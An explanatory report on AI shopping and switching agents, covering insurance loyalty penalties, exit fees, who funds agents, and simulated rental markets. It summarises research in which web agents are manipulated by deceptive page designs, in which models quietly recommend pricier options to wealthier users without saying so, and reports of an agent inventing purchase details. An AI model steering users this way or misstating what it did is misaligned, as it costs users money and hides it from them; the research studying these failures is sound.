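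Position mattered far less in this test than in the mock shop. On the models most sensitive to price, first place was worth at most 3.2% of the price, although it was worth 14% on GPT-4o mini and over 80% on two weaker models. Position probably mattered less because the two products were otherwise the same, so a price difference was decisive. In the mock shop, the products differed in brand and ratings, and raising a product's price by 1% reduced its sales by only about 2%. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, a 2026 market model, assumes that position counts eight to ten times as much as differences in quality and price. That assumption seems too strong for agents buying standard motor cover, and more plausible for weak models choosing between phone or television packages.

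### Pages designed to steer agents

Li and colleagues ran the most demanding test of agents on whole web pages. Their nine imitation marketplaces used eight common sales tactics, including sponsored listings, preselected extras, fees disclosed late and claims that stock was running out. None of the pages gave a false price or product detail, and each task had exactly one best product. Agents from five model families bought that product in 78.6% of attempts when the tactics were off and in 17.3% when all eight were on.

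The newest models did much better than older ones. In the general shop with every tactic on, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored close to zero at a low reasoning setting, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51.7% at the low setting and 90% at a high one. But when the researchers spread 2,112 products over 88 pages, the high-setting version failed all 50 times because it stopped on the first page. It had succeeded 90% of the time with the tactics off.

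Most failures came from how the agents searched. They stopped once they had found something acceptable, and they gave more weight to whichever preference the customer mentioned first. Asked for a light laptop with long battery life, GPT-5.6 Sol usually bought the lightest one it had looked at. With the order reversed, it usually bought the one with the longest battery life. Its score on the large shop rose from zero to 80% when it wrote down the request before browsing and used a tool to check the evidence before buying. Similar advice in its instructions raised the score only to 13%.

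Earlier tests had suggested that better models might be worse at resisting manipulation. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025), agents faced with a single deceptive design fell for it 41% of the time, and the most capable agents were the most vulnerable. According to *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), *DECEPTICON* (2025) also found that susceptibility grew with model size. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) warns that extra reasoning alone is unlikely to solve the problem and can make some nudges work better. Li and colleagues' results are more encouraging, perhaps because their tasks had one correct answer, so agents could use extra reasoning to check facts.

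Even a capable agent can miss a simple discrepancy. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) raised the checkout total above the sum of the items, by 20% in one example. GPT-5.1 consistently missed the change, even when instructed to check the sum. Inflating the total is closer to fraud than to obfuscation, and an ordinary program that added up the items would catch it.

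These scores overstate how much money a switching agent would lose. Li and colleagues count the second-best product as a failure, even if it costs only a little more. Someone renewing car insurance also chooses from dozens of insurers rather than 2,112 products, and the agent can collect quotes directly from insurers instead of relying on a marketplace's ranking.

### Exit fees and minimum terms

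Even with an agent that compares offers perfectly, a customer still has to pay any exit fee to leave a contract. In the two-year example, half of customers have agents, the introductory price is £267 and the renewal price is £400. If every insurer also charges £50 to customers who leave after a year, insurers collect £5,000 in profit from renewals and £2,500 in exit fees for every 100 customers. Competition leads them to spread this £7,500 over 150 introductory policies, which lowers the introductory price to £250.

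An agent that plans to switch after a year should add the exit fee to the introductory price, which brings the cost of one year's cover to £300. An insurer without an exit fee would have to charge the same to someone sure to leave. If the fee is any higher, agent users do better by paying £300 for a policy without one. They can take a discounted policy in the second year, since they will not need cover after that and so will never pay its exit fee.

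If agents look only at introductory prices, insurers can raise the fee much further. With a £200 fee, the introductory price falls to £200. After a year, a customer pays £400 whether they stay or pay the fee and buy a new policy elsewhere.

| Half of customers have agents | Agent user's two-year bill | Non-user's two-year bill |
|---|---|---|
| No exit fee | £533 | £667 |
| £50 exit fee | £550 | £650 |
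| £200 exit fee, counted at sign-up | £550 | £650 |
| £200 exit fee, overlooked at sign-up | £600 | £600 |

Insurers compete the extra money away, so the fees only reduce what agent users save at non-users' expense.

Firms do gain from exit fees where they do not compete for new customers. If every insurer charges £300 for the first year, £400 at renewal and £100 to leave, a customer with an agent saves nothing by switching and pays £700 over two years, the same as before agents existed. An agent that considers the fee at sign-up cannot avoid it if every insurer's contract includes one.

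Firms can also gain by tying customers in before those customers get an agent. Suppose a customer expects to pay £400 in each of the next two years and accepts a two-year fixed deal at £380 a year. A year later the customer gets an agent that could have found cover for the second year at £300. Without the deal, the two years would have cost £700 instead of £760. A firm that expects agents to spread therefore has a reason to offer long contracts now, and to aim them at its least active customers.

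Long contracts make people look at the later price, which is a drawback for firms. The free months in Andre and colleagues' survey appealed to far fewer people when the contract tied them in. An exit fee in the small print draws less attention than a two-year commitment, at least from people without agents.

A longer term can also benefit both sides. If signing up a customer costs an insurer £30, a two-year contract costs £630 to provide. While few people have agents, agent users would refuse the contract at that price because switching every year costs them less. Once about three-quarters of customers have agents, introductory discounts are so small that the contract is cheaper than switching, and it saves the cost of a second sign-up.

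### Bundles and reward points

A bundle can work as an exit fee that never expires. Suppose a company charges £400 a year for broadband, £250 for a mobile contract and £600 for both. Switching to a rival that sells broadband for £370 saves £30 but loses the £50 bundle discount, so the agent should stay. If another firm sells the mobile contract for £220, moving both services saves £10, but only if both contracts end at about the same time. An agent can track the dates and ask for matching ones in the next contract, which few people would bother to do. The company gains most when one part of the bundle has no substitute, because rivals then have to compensate the customer for losing it.

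Reward points work similarly if customers lose them when they leave. An agent can value points at what its owner would spend, counting a £60 balance as £30 if the owner would use only half of it. This weakens the lock-in from points, but it also gives firms another way to treat agent users differently.

Suppose 80% of customers have agents and each sign-up costs an insurer £30, so the introductory price is £319 and the renewal price £400. One insurer offers renewing customers £90 in points, which they can take off their bill if they claim by a deadline. Agents always claim, so their owners pay £310. They stay because this is less than any rival's introductory price, and the insurer makes £10 on each of them. Customers without agents who forget to claim still pay £400. The insurer doesn't need to detect who has an agent, and the scheme pays for itself as long as fewer than about 44% of customers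 without agents claim their points.

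## Who pays the agent

Reward points and exit fees give customers a reason to stay. An insurer can also pay the agent's provider, the company that runs the agent, to bring in new customers or leave existing ones where they are. How much these payments change the agent's recommendations depends on how the provider makes its money.

### Four ways to fund an agent

A provider can charge users a subscription, a fee that stays the same whatever the agent does. It can take a commission from a supplier for each customer the agent brings. It can sell advertising, so that firms pay to have their offers shown whether or not anyone buys. Or it can charge users a share of what the agent saves them.

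Suppose one of the neighbours faces a renewal price of £400. Insurer X would charge £270 and pays no commission. Insurer Y would charge £300 and pays £40 for each new customer. A switch costs the provider £5 in computing and checks. The table shows what the provider makes from each outcome if a subscription costs £20 a year, the share of savings is 20%, and Y would pay £3 for an advertisement.

| Funding | Neighbour stays at £400 | Neighbour moves to X at £270 | Neighbour moves to Y at £300 |
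|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | £20 | £15 | £15 |
| Commission | £0 | −£5 | £35 |
| Advertising | £3 | −£2 | −£2 |
| Share of savings | £0 | £21 | £15 |

With commission, the provider does best if the neighbour moves to Y and pays £30 more than necessary. With a subscription or advertising, it saves £5 by doing nothing. A subscription provider still has a reason to work, because a user who never saves money may cancel.

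Only a fee based on a share of savings ranks the outcomes as the neighbour would, but it also means the provider gains when insurers raise renewal prices. If the neighbour's insurer asked for £500 instead of £400, the fee for moving to X would rise from £26 to £46.

Users can also pay the fee without saving money overall. Once everyone in the two-year example has an agent, users pay £600 for cover, the same as before agents existed, plus a £20 fee for the £100 that the agent still saves them at renewal.

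### Commissions and prices

Price comparison sites are the closest precedent for agents paid by commission. In Britain people use them for free, and an insurer pays a fee when someone buys its policy through the site. The sites make firms compete harder, but firms also have to recover the fees. In the economist David Ronayne's model in *Price Comparison Websites* (2021), where all firms sell the same product, introducing one comparison site raises prices for all customers, including those who never use it, and adding more sites tends to raise prices further.

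The two-year example shows how insurers can pass agents' fees on to customers who don't use agents. Half of customers have agents, and insurers now pay £40 for every policy sold through one. They charge new customers the same price whether or not they use an agent.

| Half of customers have agents | Introductory price | Agent user's two-year bill | Non-user's two-year bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commission | £267 | £533 | £667 |
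| £40 commission | £293 | £587 | £693 |

Before agents, everyone paid £600. Now an agent user saves only £13 and a non-user pays £93 more, while the provider collects £80 for each user. Ronayne's argument is weaker where people would otherwise never compare prices, because an agent then introduces competition, which can be worth more than the fee.

Insurers could spare non-users the cost of the agent's commission by charging £40 less to people who buy direct. But then agent users could use the agent to compare prices and buy direct themselves, and the provider would earn nothing from those sales. A provider that relies on commission therefore has a reason to want contracts that stop insurers from selling more cheaply elsewhere.

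Such contracts have already led to a legal fight in Britain, where Compare the Market's agreements with many home insurers barred them from quoting lower prices on rival comparison sites. Made-up numbers illustrate the CMA's concern. If every site charges £50 a sale and one cuts its fee to £30, insurers would normally quote £20 less on that site, and it would win customers. The clause prevents this unless insurers also cut their prices on Compare the Market. The cheaper site loses £20 a sale and gains few customers, so fees stay high.

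In November 2020 the CMA fined Compare the Market's owner, BGL, £17.9 million over contract clauses that stopped home insurers from offering lower prices on rival comparison sites. The Competition Appeal Tribunal overturned the decision in August 2022, finding that the CMA had defined the market wrongly and had not proved that the clauses harmed competition. The ruling concerned the evidence in that case, and the CMA had already banned similar clauses in motor insurance in 2015 after a separate investigation. If the provider of a popular agent demanded the same promise from insurers, a regulator would probably have to measure the effect on prices to win a case against it.

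### Automatic energy switching in Britain

British households could hand over energy switching to a service years before Muse. Users of services such as Flipper and Look After My Bills described their home and energy use once and gave standing permission to switch. The service then looked for a better tariff, told the user about it, and switched them unless they objected.

Flipper charged users about £25 a year and took no commission, so it could consider tariffs from any supplier. Look After My Bills was free to users and chose among suppliers that paid it a commission. A supplier could therefore keep its tariffs off Look After My Bills by refusing to pay, and a tariff priced too low to cover a commission would not appear there.

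Neither service depended on the old supplier. In the British energy market, the new supplier arranges the switch, and the old one can object only on limited grounds, such as an unpaid debt.

Both models depended on suppliers wanting new customers, and in the second half of 2021 suppliers stopped wanting them. Wholesale gas prices rose steeply. The regulator, Ofgem, caps the price of default tariffs for people who have not chosen a deal, and it then changed the cap only twice a year. The cap fell far behind the cost of energy, so suppliers lost money on each new customer. Suppliers withdrew their cheap deals, more than two dozen went out of business, and the remaining fixed deals cost more than the capped tariff.

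Staying put was then usually the cheapest choice, so automatic switching services paid by commission had no income, and those paid by subscription had no savings to offer. In April 2022 Ofgem also temporarily banned tariffs open only to new customers, which removed the discounts that had made frequent switching worthwhile. Agents that depend on introductory discounts in insurance or broadband face the same risk, though a price shock as large as the one in gas is less likely there.

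### How Muse and Dots make money

Meta launched Muse with subscriptions for heavy users and plans to add commission. Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) that the agent carries no advertising, and Meta promises in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that Muse does not share users' conversations with the company's advertising systems. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a September keynote speech that the company expected to profit from "a small fee from transactions" (quoted in Reece, *Muse’s mission*, 2026).

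In October Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that businesses would pay when Muse, Meta's AI agent, helped them complete a sale. By then more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, and shopping was its most common use, according to Osmonbekov's *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026). Meta has not disclosed the rate, which businesses will pay it or when it will start, according to 李's Wallstreetcn article *高管揭示Meta AI订阅变现新路*.

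OpenAI has so far chosen subscriptions. It launched its agent, Dots, on 29 September for paying ChatGPT users only (*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*, 2026). In November it began testing Dots on its $20-a-month plan (Dent, *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents*, 2026), and Forlini reported wider access in December (*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said to expect a product for billions of people "someday". Most of them would probably not pay $20 a month, so that product may need another source of income.

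Meta may find it hard to meet its ambitions with a small fee. Zuckerberg said that the company earns several hundred dollars a year from each American user of its existing apps and expects Muse to bring in more. If the target were $300 and the fee 3%, a user would have to spend $10,000 a year through Muse, or make 50 purchases of $200, roughly the average so far. Subscriptions would cover part of the target, but Meta would still have a reason to look for suppliers willing to pay more than 3%.

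A fee on sales also rewards only some of the work that reduces a loyalty penalty. The provider earns money when a user buys a new policy, but not when the agent cancels a forgotten subscription or persuades the current supplier to cut a bill. Early users praised Muse for both of these jobs.

Existing suppliers could also pay the agent's provider, and they can often afford to pay the most. In the two-year example, the neighbour's insurer makes £100 if the neighbour renews at £400, so it could offer the provider almost that much to keep the customer. A rival that expects the neighbour to leave again after a year breaks even at £300, so it could pay a £40 commission only by charging £340. A provider that chose whichever insurer paid it most would keep the neighbour with their current insurer and collect up to £100. The neighbour would still pay the loyalty penalty, but most of it would go to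 the provider instead of the insurer. Meta has described fees only for completed sales, though a renewal is arguably a sale.

### Steering when nobody pays

Agents can also favour expensive options without any payment from suppliers. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran 325,000 trials in which 13 language models recommended flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes to invented people. Each model chose five options from the same list of 200, at fixed prices. The requests, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", gave no hint of the user's wealth. The trials varied the personal information the model could see, either in a profile or in the user's emails.

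Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier people in every category with reliable results. The table shows how much more the options recommended to wealthy users cost, on average, than those recommended to poor users.

| Model | Flight | Health insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |

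The gap between wealthy and poor users came mostly from upselling the wealthy. Compared with insurance recommended without personal information, the insurance recommended to wealthy users cost $172 a month more, while the insurance recommended to poor users cost only $14 a month less.

A gap is not always a mistake, since wealthy people may want better service, as Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge. This explanation is less persuasive for insurance, where wealthier users got plans with lower deductibles. People with savings can most easily afford a high deductible.

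Even when users asked for the cheapest flight, which is a clearer request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5 ($21) and Claude Opus 4.8 ($20). The models seldom mentioned that they had weighed anything other than price. When users set a limit in dollars, the gap fell close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini. Someone renewing insurance would therefore do better to ask for the same cover at under £320 than to ask for a cheap policy.

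Hiding the user's financial details also removed most of the gap, but hiding other details did not. Hiding employment information increased GPT-5.5's insurance gap by 40%. When models could read only the user's emails, the flight gap was still about a third as large, on average, as when they had the profile. A switching agent usually needs access to the inbox to find renewal notices, so it will often have the same clues.

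The study used single exchanges with invented people who were either clearly rich or clearly poor, and it could not measure whether real users would have regretted the choices. An agent also has less room to upsell when renewing a home policy than when choosing from 200 health plans. Even so, the results mean that a provider could be entirely honest about its commissions and still run an agent that overspends.

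### Whether competition keeps agents loyal

The usual answer to these worries is that users will leave a disloyal agent for a better one. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, give some grounds for optimism. They distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which people take from site to site, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends its visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. They expect a platform's agent to be convenient but liable to steer people towards what suits the platform, and a user's own agent to serve the user better.

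Muse is hard to place in this scheme. It works across many sites and follows its user's instructions, like a bring-your-own agent, but Meta plans to charge the businesses where it shops. A portable agent is therefore not necessarily independent, because the company that runs it may be paid by the businesses it buys from.

Shahidi and colleagues also expect providers to have less pricing power than human agents, because software costs almost nothing to copy. They suggest that advertising could pay for agents entirely, or that paid versions could subsidise free ones. Competition that drives the user's price towards zero can make agents less loyal to the user, because it leaves sellers as the obvious source of income.

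Competition can punish disloyalty only if users notice it. The neighbour whose bill falls from £400 to £300 sees the £100 saving but not the £270 offer that the agent left out. Muse gives its user a full record of what it has done, but this helps only someone who reads it and knows which insurers are missing. Users may not even read the requests they approve. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve each small action can start doing so by reflex.

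Reported savings are no better as a check. When Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, challenged Muse users to save $1,000, many replies came from Meta staff, and nobody had independently checked the savings (Dina, *Meta's AI chief wants Muse to make you $1,000*, 2026). An agent can also get the facts wrong. Internal posts described Muse making up information about purchases (Reuters, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, 2026).

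In a made-up example, a provider earns a £10 commission per user each year if its agent always picks the best policy, and £40 if the agent picks one that pays it more. Over five years, a loyal provider earns £50 from each user. A disloyal provider loses every user who notices, but if half of its remaining users notice each year, it still earns an average of about £78 per user. Because loyal service earns so little, disloyalty is more profitable unless at least about four in five users notice and leave each year.

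Asking a second agent takes a few minutes and could reveal an offer that the first one left out. This works best if the two are funded differently, because agents that depend on commission from the same insurers may leave out the same policies. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to rely on benchmarks and to use agents to evaluate other agents. A consumer group could do this checking for everyone by sending every popular agent the same requests from invented customers. It would have to vary the customers, since an agent that treats rich and poor users differently could pass a test that used only one kind.

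Users who notice also have to switch agents, which gets harder the longer they keep one. Muse remembers what its user mentions, including friends' dietary restrictions. A new agent would start without these memories, and the user would have to reconnect email, calendar and accounts and decide what it may do with each. Muse cannot read the passwords it uses, so it cannot pass them to a new agent. Logins kept in a separate password manager are easier to move.

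A new agent could do much of this work, just as it can fill in an insurer's forms, but somebody still has to decide to replace the old one. In Andre and colleagues' survey, people who planned to switch a contract usually turned down an agency that would have switched it for them. They may be no quicker to replace an agent that seems to work.

### A loyalty penalty for the agent itself

Insurers charge a loyalty penalty under those conditions, and an agent's provider could too. Suppose an agent costs its provider £10 a year to run, and replacing it takes a user £30 worth of trouble. If rivals offer agents at cost, the provider can charge existing users £40 a year and make £30 on each. Under full competition, providers would give that £30 back in the first year by paying people £20 to sign up and covering the £10 running cost.

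A provider that pays people to join will attract some who take the money and never use the agent. If the lowest practical price is zero, the provider loses £10 in the first year and makes £30 in the second, for a total profit of £20. The user pays £40 over two years for a service that costs the provider £20.

Muse's generous free tier could be an introductory price. Osmonbekov notes that Muse is expensive to run, and that Meta's spending on equipment and buildings, much of it for AI, left it with negative free cash flow of $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That doesn't prove Meta intends to raise prices later, and commissions may cover the cost. But a firm that loses a lot of money on new users has a reason to recover it from users who stay.

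An agent provider could penalise loyal users without raising its price. It could search thoroughly with its best model for newcomers, who are still comparing agents, and use a cheaper model or a shorter list of insurers for people who have not changed agents in years. If the weaker search missed a policy £30 cheaper, the loyal user would pay a £30 penalty that no bill showed. The equal-price rule for British insurers would not prevent this, because each insurer could be charging new and existing customers the same.

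An agent that reviews its user's subscriptions could also review the subscription to the agent itself, but its provider has little reason to make that easy. Britain dealt with similar reluctance among banks and broadband companies by having the new supplier arrange the switch. A comparable service for agents would have to move the user's permissions, logins and the agent's memories of the user, as well as the account.

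## Simulated markets in which sellers adapt

The two-year insurance example assumes how insurers will respond to agents. In a simulation, sellers can choose their own response, and researchers can measure what customers end up paying. In October 2026, Huang and Xiao built a simulated car-rental market in which language models play the customers, their agents and the rental firms.

Each rental is a separate sale, so this market has no renewal price and no loyalty penalty. But the firms advertise prices below cost and recover the loss through charges that many customers fail to avoid, much as insurers recover introductory discounts at renewal.

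### The contract, the renters and the firms

Six firms each charge about $70 a day for a car that costs them $80 a day to provide. They make up the difference with two contingent fees in their twenty-clause rental agreements.

The first fee is a refuelling charge of up to $15, due if the tank comes back less than seven-eighths full. Only the renter can avoid it, by spending an hour at the pump after the last drive. The second is a bundle of extras costing up to $12, which the firm adds to every booking unless someone cancels it online before a deadline. An AI agent can do that, so it can help with the second fee but not the first.

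Each renter has a ten-hour day with some fixed appointments, and picks one action for each free hour, such as running an errand worth about $8. Renters who never book a car pay $120 for taxis. The renters' instructions don't mention the fees or the deadline.

In Huang and Xiao's simulation, a market has 200 renters, 40 of whom rent in any period. Half of the 200 receive an agent, which the paper calls an assistant. A tenth never receive one, and their spending shows how non-users are affected. Some assistants only give advice and set reminders. Others can also cancel the extras once the renter has approved the plan, which is close to how Muse works.

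In every period, each firm sees its own accounts and a recommendation from pricing software. It then makes several choices:

- how large each fee should be, and whether to show it in the listing or bury it in the agreement
- whether to obstruct cancellation, for example by accepting it only by phone
- whether to earn a transparency badge by listing both fees and obstructing nothing
- what daily rate to charge, within 10% of the software's figure

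Firms never learn which renters have assistants.

Huang and Xiao run each market for eight periods without assistants, then copy it and run the copies for another 24. The copies differ in whether assistants are introduced and whether firms can adapt or must keep their prices and fees fixed. All the copies have the same renters, days and random draws, so a difference between two copies should come mostly from the assistants or from the firms' response to them. The main results are averages over the last eight periods.

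### What the assistants did for renters

The simulated renters opened a rental agreement on 82.5% of days but cancelled the extras in time on only 36% of rentals. That share rose to 97% with an assistant that could cancel for them and to 93% with one that only gave advice. The renters mostly knew about the fee already, and the assistant got them to act.

Real people may not follow advice so reliably, since the consumers in Andre and colleagues' survey left most of their planned switches undone.

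Renters with an assistant also never ended the day without a car, which happened to unassisted renters about one day in six. Assistants did not improve refuelling, which renters did on 72% of the days when they needed to without an assistant and on 67% with one that could cancel the extras.

When a firm accepted cancellations only by phone, renters using assistants cancelled in time on at most 13% of rentals. Unlike Muse, these assistants could not make calls.

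### What was left after firms responded

Before running the main experiment, Huang and Xiao made a forecast using a simpler market in which both renters and firms follow fixed rules based on the measured behaviour. For assistants that could cancel, the table compares the forecast with the average of thirty full markets.

| Dollars per renter per day, except the share | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
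| Agent users' saving on the first day | 13.8 | 13.3 |
| Agent users' saving in the last eight periods | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| Rise in the daily rate | 9.6 | 4.4 |
| Share of lost fee income that firms recovered | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Non-users' extra spending | 3.6 | 0.4 |

If the firms had not changed their prices and fees, agent users would have saved $13.7 a day. They saved $8.7, a little under two-thirds of that.

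Of that $8.7, $5.0 came from lower bills and $3.7 from completed bookings. Agent users went without a car on 0.2% of days, down from 14.8%, and each missed booking had cost a renter about $25 more than renting would have. Firms had little reason to undo the saving from completed bookings, since each one is also a sale. The $5.0 is the better guide to insurance or broadband, where a customer who does nothing usually stays covered or connected. Lower bills saved roughly $10 on the first day, nearly three-quarters of that day's total, so about half of the saving from lower bills lasted.

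Assistants cost the firms an average of $4.3 in fees per rental. For each dollar lost, firms regained $1.20 through higher daily rates but gave up another 65 cents by cutting their fees. They therefore recovered 55 cents overall, with a wide margin of error of about 24 to 86 cents. In a fifth of cases, a firm dropped both fees for the period, which almost never happened without assistants.

This explains why non-users paid hardly any more. They faced the higher daily rate, but the share of rentals on which firms billed them for the extras fell by 30 percentage points. The extras cost up to $12 each time, so this saved non-users up to $3.6 per rental on average, and the refuelling charge fell too. Overall, the average change for non-users was between a saving of $0.6 and an extra cost of $1.3, which rules out the forecast increase of $3.6.

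The thirty markets came in two batches, however, and the batches differ a good deal. Huang and Xiao planned ten markets, then added twenty under rules they set before running the additional markets. In the next table, the figures marked "about" are calculated from the other two columns.

| | First ten markets | Next twenty | All thirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent users' lasting saving | $4.2 | about $11 | $8.7 |
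| Rise in the daily rate | about $7 | $3.1 | $4.4 |
| Share of lost fees recovered | about 1 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Non-users' extra spending | $1.7 | −$0.3 | $0.4 |

In the first ten markets, firms recovered roughly everything they had lost, partly at the expense of non-users. In the next twenty, they recovered a third. Only the first batch raised warnings about whether the markets were viable, so the second may be more trustworthy. But both batches used the same design, and lasting savings were $4 in the first and $11 in the second, so the average of $8.7 is much less certain than its stated margin of $1.4 suggests.

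Advice also saved renters more than direct cancellation in the first ten markets, the only ones in which Huang and Xiao tested both. Renters with advisory assistants saved $8.1 a day, almost twice as much as renters whose assistants could cancel for them.

### How the choice of seller changed the result

Huang and Xiao reran the market with different sellers and renters. Non-users did worse where they had been paying high fees before assistants arrived.

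| Version of the market | Non-users' fees before assistants | Change in non-users' spending |
|---|---|---|
| Original sellers, renters who follow rules and don't read terms | $14.6 | +$5.6 |
| Firms and renters both follow fixed rules (the forecast) | $12.7 | +$3.6 |
| Main experiment | $12.7 | +$0.4 |
| Different language model as seller | $2 to $6 | −$2.7 |
| Pricing software sets the fees | $2 to $6 | −$2.6 |
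| Different language model in every role | $2 to $6 | −$4.7 |

Only the forecast's $3.6 and the last row's saving are clearly different from zero, so the pattern is suggestive at best. The seller model's effect on fees is much clearer. When Huang and Xiao kept the same renters and assistants but replaced the model playing the firms, the new sellers charged no fees in 87% of cases, all earned the badge and none obstructed cancellation.

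The pricing software also set the fees in six of the markets. It bases fees on how many renters pay them, so it stops recommending a fee that most renters avoid. Firms knew about the change in advance and almost always proposed the software's fees themselves. The share of cases with no fees rose from 19% to 89%.

Agent users then saved less, $5.1 a day over the whole run instead of $10.4. Most of the difference came from their own spending, which rose from $90.9 to $94.7. While firms charged fees, other people's fees subsidized the daily rate that agent users paid. Once the fees were gone, everyone paid a rate closer to the full cost. Non-users' spending fell by $3.0 when assistants arrived, compared with $0.7 when firms set the fees, but that gap is well within the margin of error.

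So the result depends on how closely a language model resembles a real firm. Zhu and Chang (2026) give reasons for doubt in *When Guardrails Look Effective*. They simulated hotel bookings between a software buyer and a software seller, and tested two rules meant to protect buyers. One stopped sellers from asking about budgets, and the other stopped them from forcing optional extras into the basic price.

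In the first version, the rules raised the total gains from trade with all three sizes of model. But buyers and sellers under the rules also used a different form for making and choosing offers. When Zhu and Chang gave everyone the same form, the increase shrank by 92% with the smallest model, and with the middle one the rules reduced the total gains.

When a seller was told to push harder for profit, its profit fell from 57.5 to 33.8 per booking, though this was tested on only three buyers. The two rules made the market as a whole worse off when sellers were programmed to maximise profit, but better off when sellers were programmed to force unwanted extras on buyers. Buyers gained the same amount in both cases, so measuring only their gains would have missed the difference.

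Huang and Xiao took several of the precautions that Zhu and Chang recommend. They measured the agents first, fixed their forecast in advance and reported how much an unchanged market varies between runs. But they could not remove the doubt about incentives. Firms in the main experiment took the software's advice on fees only a quarter of the time and gave up fees that a real pricing department might have defended.

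### What the simulation leaves out

The renters' reading habits are the least realistic part of the market. In a study that tracked real shoppers, between 0.1% and 1% opened the terms, while the simulated renters opened them on 82.5% of days. The renters failed Huang and Xiao's own realism test, and the researchers went ahead under a fallback plan that limits their conclusions to customers who read a lot and act too little.

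Renters valued the transparency badge at about $6.50, and assistants valued it at about $2. Because so many customers looked for the badge, nearly all the firms earned it, which required them to leave cancellation unobstructed. On average, 0.33 of the six firms (about 6%) were obstructing cancellation at any time. Firms have less to lose from requiring customers to cancel by phone when few customers read the terms and no badge exists. In the version of the market where renters didn't read the terms, sellers obstructed cancellation in half of their listings.

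Sellers also could not see who had an assistant, so if they dropped a fee to save money on complaints and win readers, they had to drop it for everyone. A firm able to detect agents could keep the fee for non-users and charge agent users a higher daily rate, but the simulation does not test agent detection or agent-specific pricing. Because nobody renews a rental, it also cannot show a firm raising one customer's price year after year.

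The simulations may also have been too short. Daily rates were still moving by an average of $2.1 per period at the end, so the last eight periods do not show where prices would settle. Language models can be slow to find a market price. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated a 1962 experiment in which 22 traders, each knowing only their own price limit, buy and sell a single good. Theory predicts a price of $2.00.

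With human traders, the typical gap between actual prices and $2.00 shrank from 11.8% to 3.5% of the price over five rounds. With GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 27.6% to 11.7%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it ended at 28.1%, higher than it started. In a rental market run by such models, agent users could be keeping some of their savings only because firms have not yet worked out how to take them back.

### What happened when a law cut credit card fees

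Huang and Xiao report that after an American law limited credit card fees, firms moved 0.66 of the lost fee income into other prices. This is the same share as in their forecast. They cite *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015), but that study found something quite different.

The CARD Act of 2009 stopped banks from charging customers for going over their credit limit unless the customers had agreed in advance, and it restricted late fees. Agarwal and colleagues followed 160 million accounts at the eight largest American banks from 2008 to 2012. The law covered consumer cards but not small-business cards. The two had followed similar trends until then, so the small-business cards show what would probably have happened to consumer cards without the law.

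Fees fell by 1.6% of the amount borrowed per year, or about $12 billion a year across the country. Customers with low credit scores saved most, an average of $58 a year each. Banks did not make up the lost fees by raising interest. The best estimate of the share they recovered is −0.09, or roughly nothing, and Agarwal and colleagues ruled out anything above 0.61. The 0.66 benchmark is above that limit, so the study does not support the forecast.

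In theory, two things decide how much of a lost fee firms recover. One is the pass-through rate, the share of a rise in their own costs that firms add to their prices, which is high where competition is strong. The other is how much customers notice the fee when they choose. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2014), in *A Simple Framework for Estimating Consumer Benefits from Regulating Hidden Fees*, combine them in a formula:

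share recovered = pass-through + (1 − pass-through) × share of the fee that customers notice.

Suppose a law bans a £60 insurance fee. Insurers usually pass on half of any cost increase, and customers behave as if the fee were only £6, a tenth of its real size. Insurers then recover 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 of the lost fee by raising the headline price by £33, so customers who used to pay the fee save £27. If everyone had counted the full fee when choosing, the price would rise by £60 and the ban would save them nothing.

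Credit cards were at the other extreme. Earlier research had found that card interest rates barely moved when banks' costs changed, and customers hardly noticed late fees. If pass-through is zero and customers notice a tenth of the fee, the formula gives 0.1. In an online appendix, Agarwal and colleagues assume slightly more pass-through and get 0.19. Both figures are well within the range the study allows.

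Agents would probably raise both numbers in the formula, since they count every fee and make firms compete harder. Firms in a market with many agents should therefore recover more of a lost fee than the card companies did. The formula is only a rough guide, because the law cut fees for everyone, while an agent removes them only for its owner.

| Income that firms lost | Share recovered in other prices |
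|---|---|
| Credit card fees, after the 2009 law | about none, and at most 61% |
| Fees that shops pay banks on debit cards, after a cap | about 30% |
| Rental fees, in the simulation | 55% |
| Airline baggage fees, if a law banned them | 100% (predicted) |

### Later evidence from credit cards

The CARD Act also limited a practice much closer to price walking, in which banks raised the interest rate on an existing customer's card more or less when they liked. Nelson (2025), in *Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market*, found that about half of all accounts used for borrowing had at least one such increase each year before the law, and almost none did afterward.

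The cheapest deals became more expensive, as introductory prices did in British insurance. Among customers with similar credit scores, the lowest quarter of interest rates rose relative to the average, by more than one percentage point for most people with good scores and more than two for people with poor scores. For over 30% of the safest borrowers with poor scores, cards now cost more than borrowing was worth to them.

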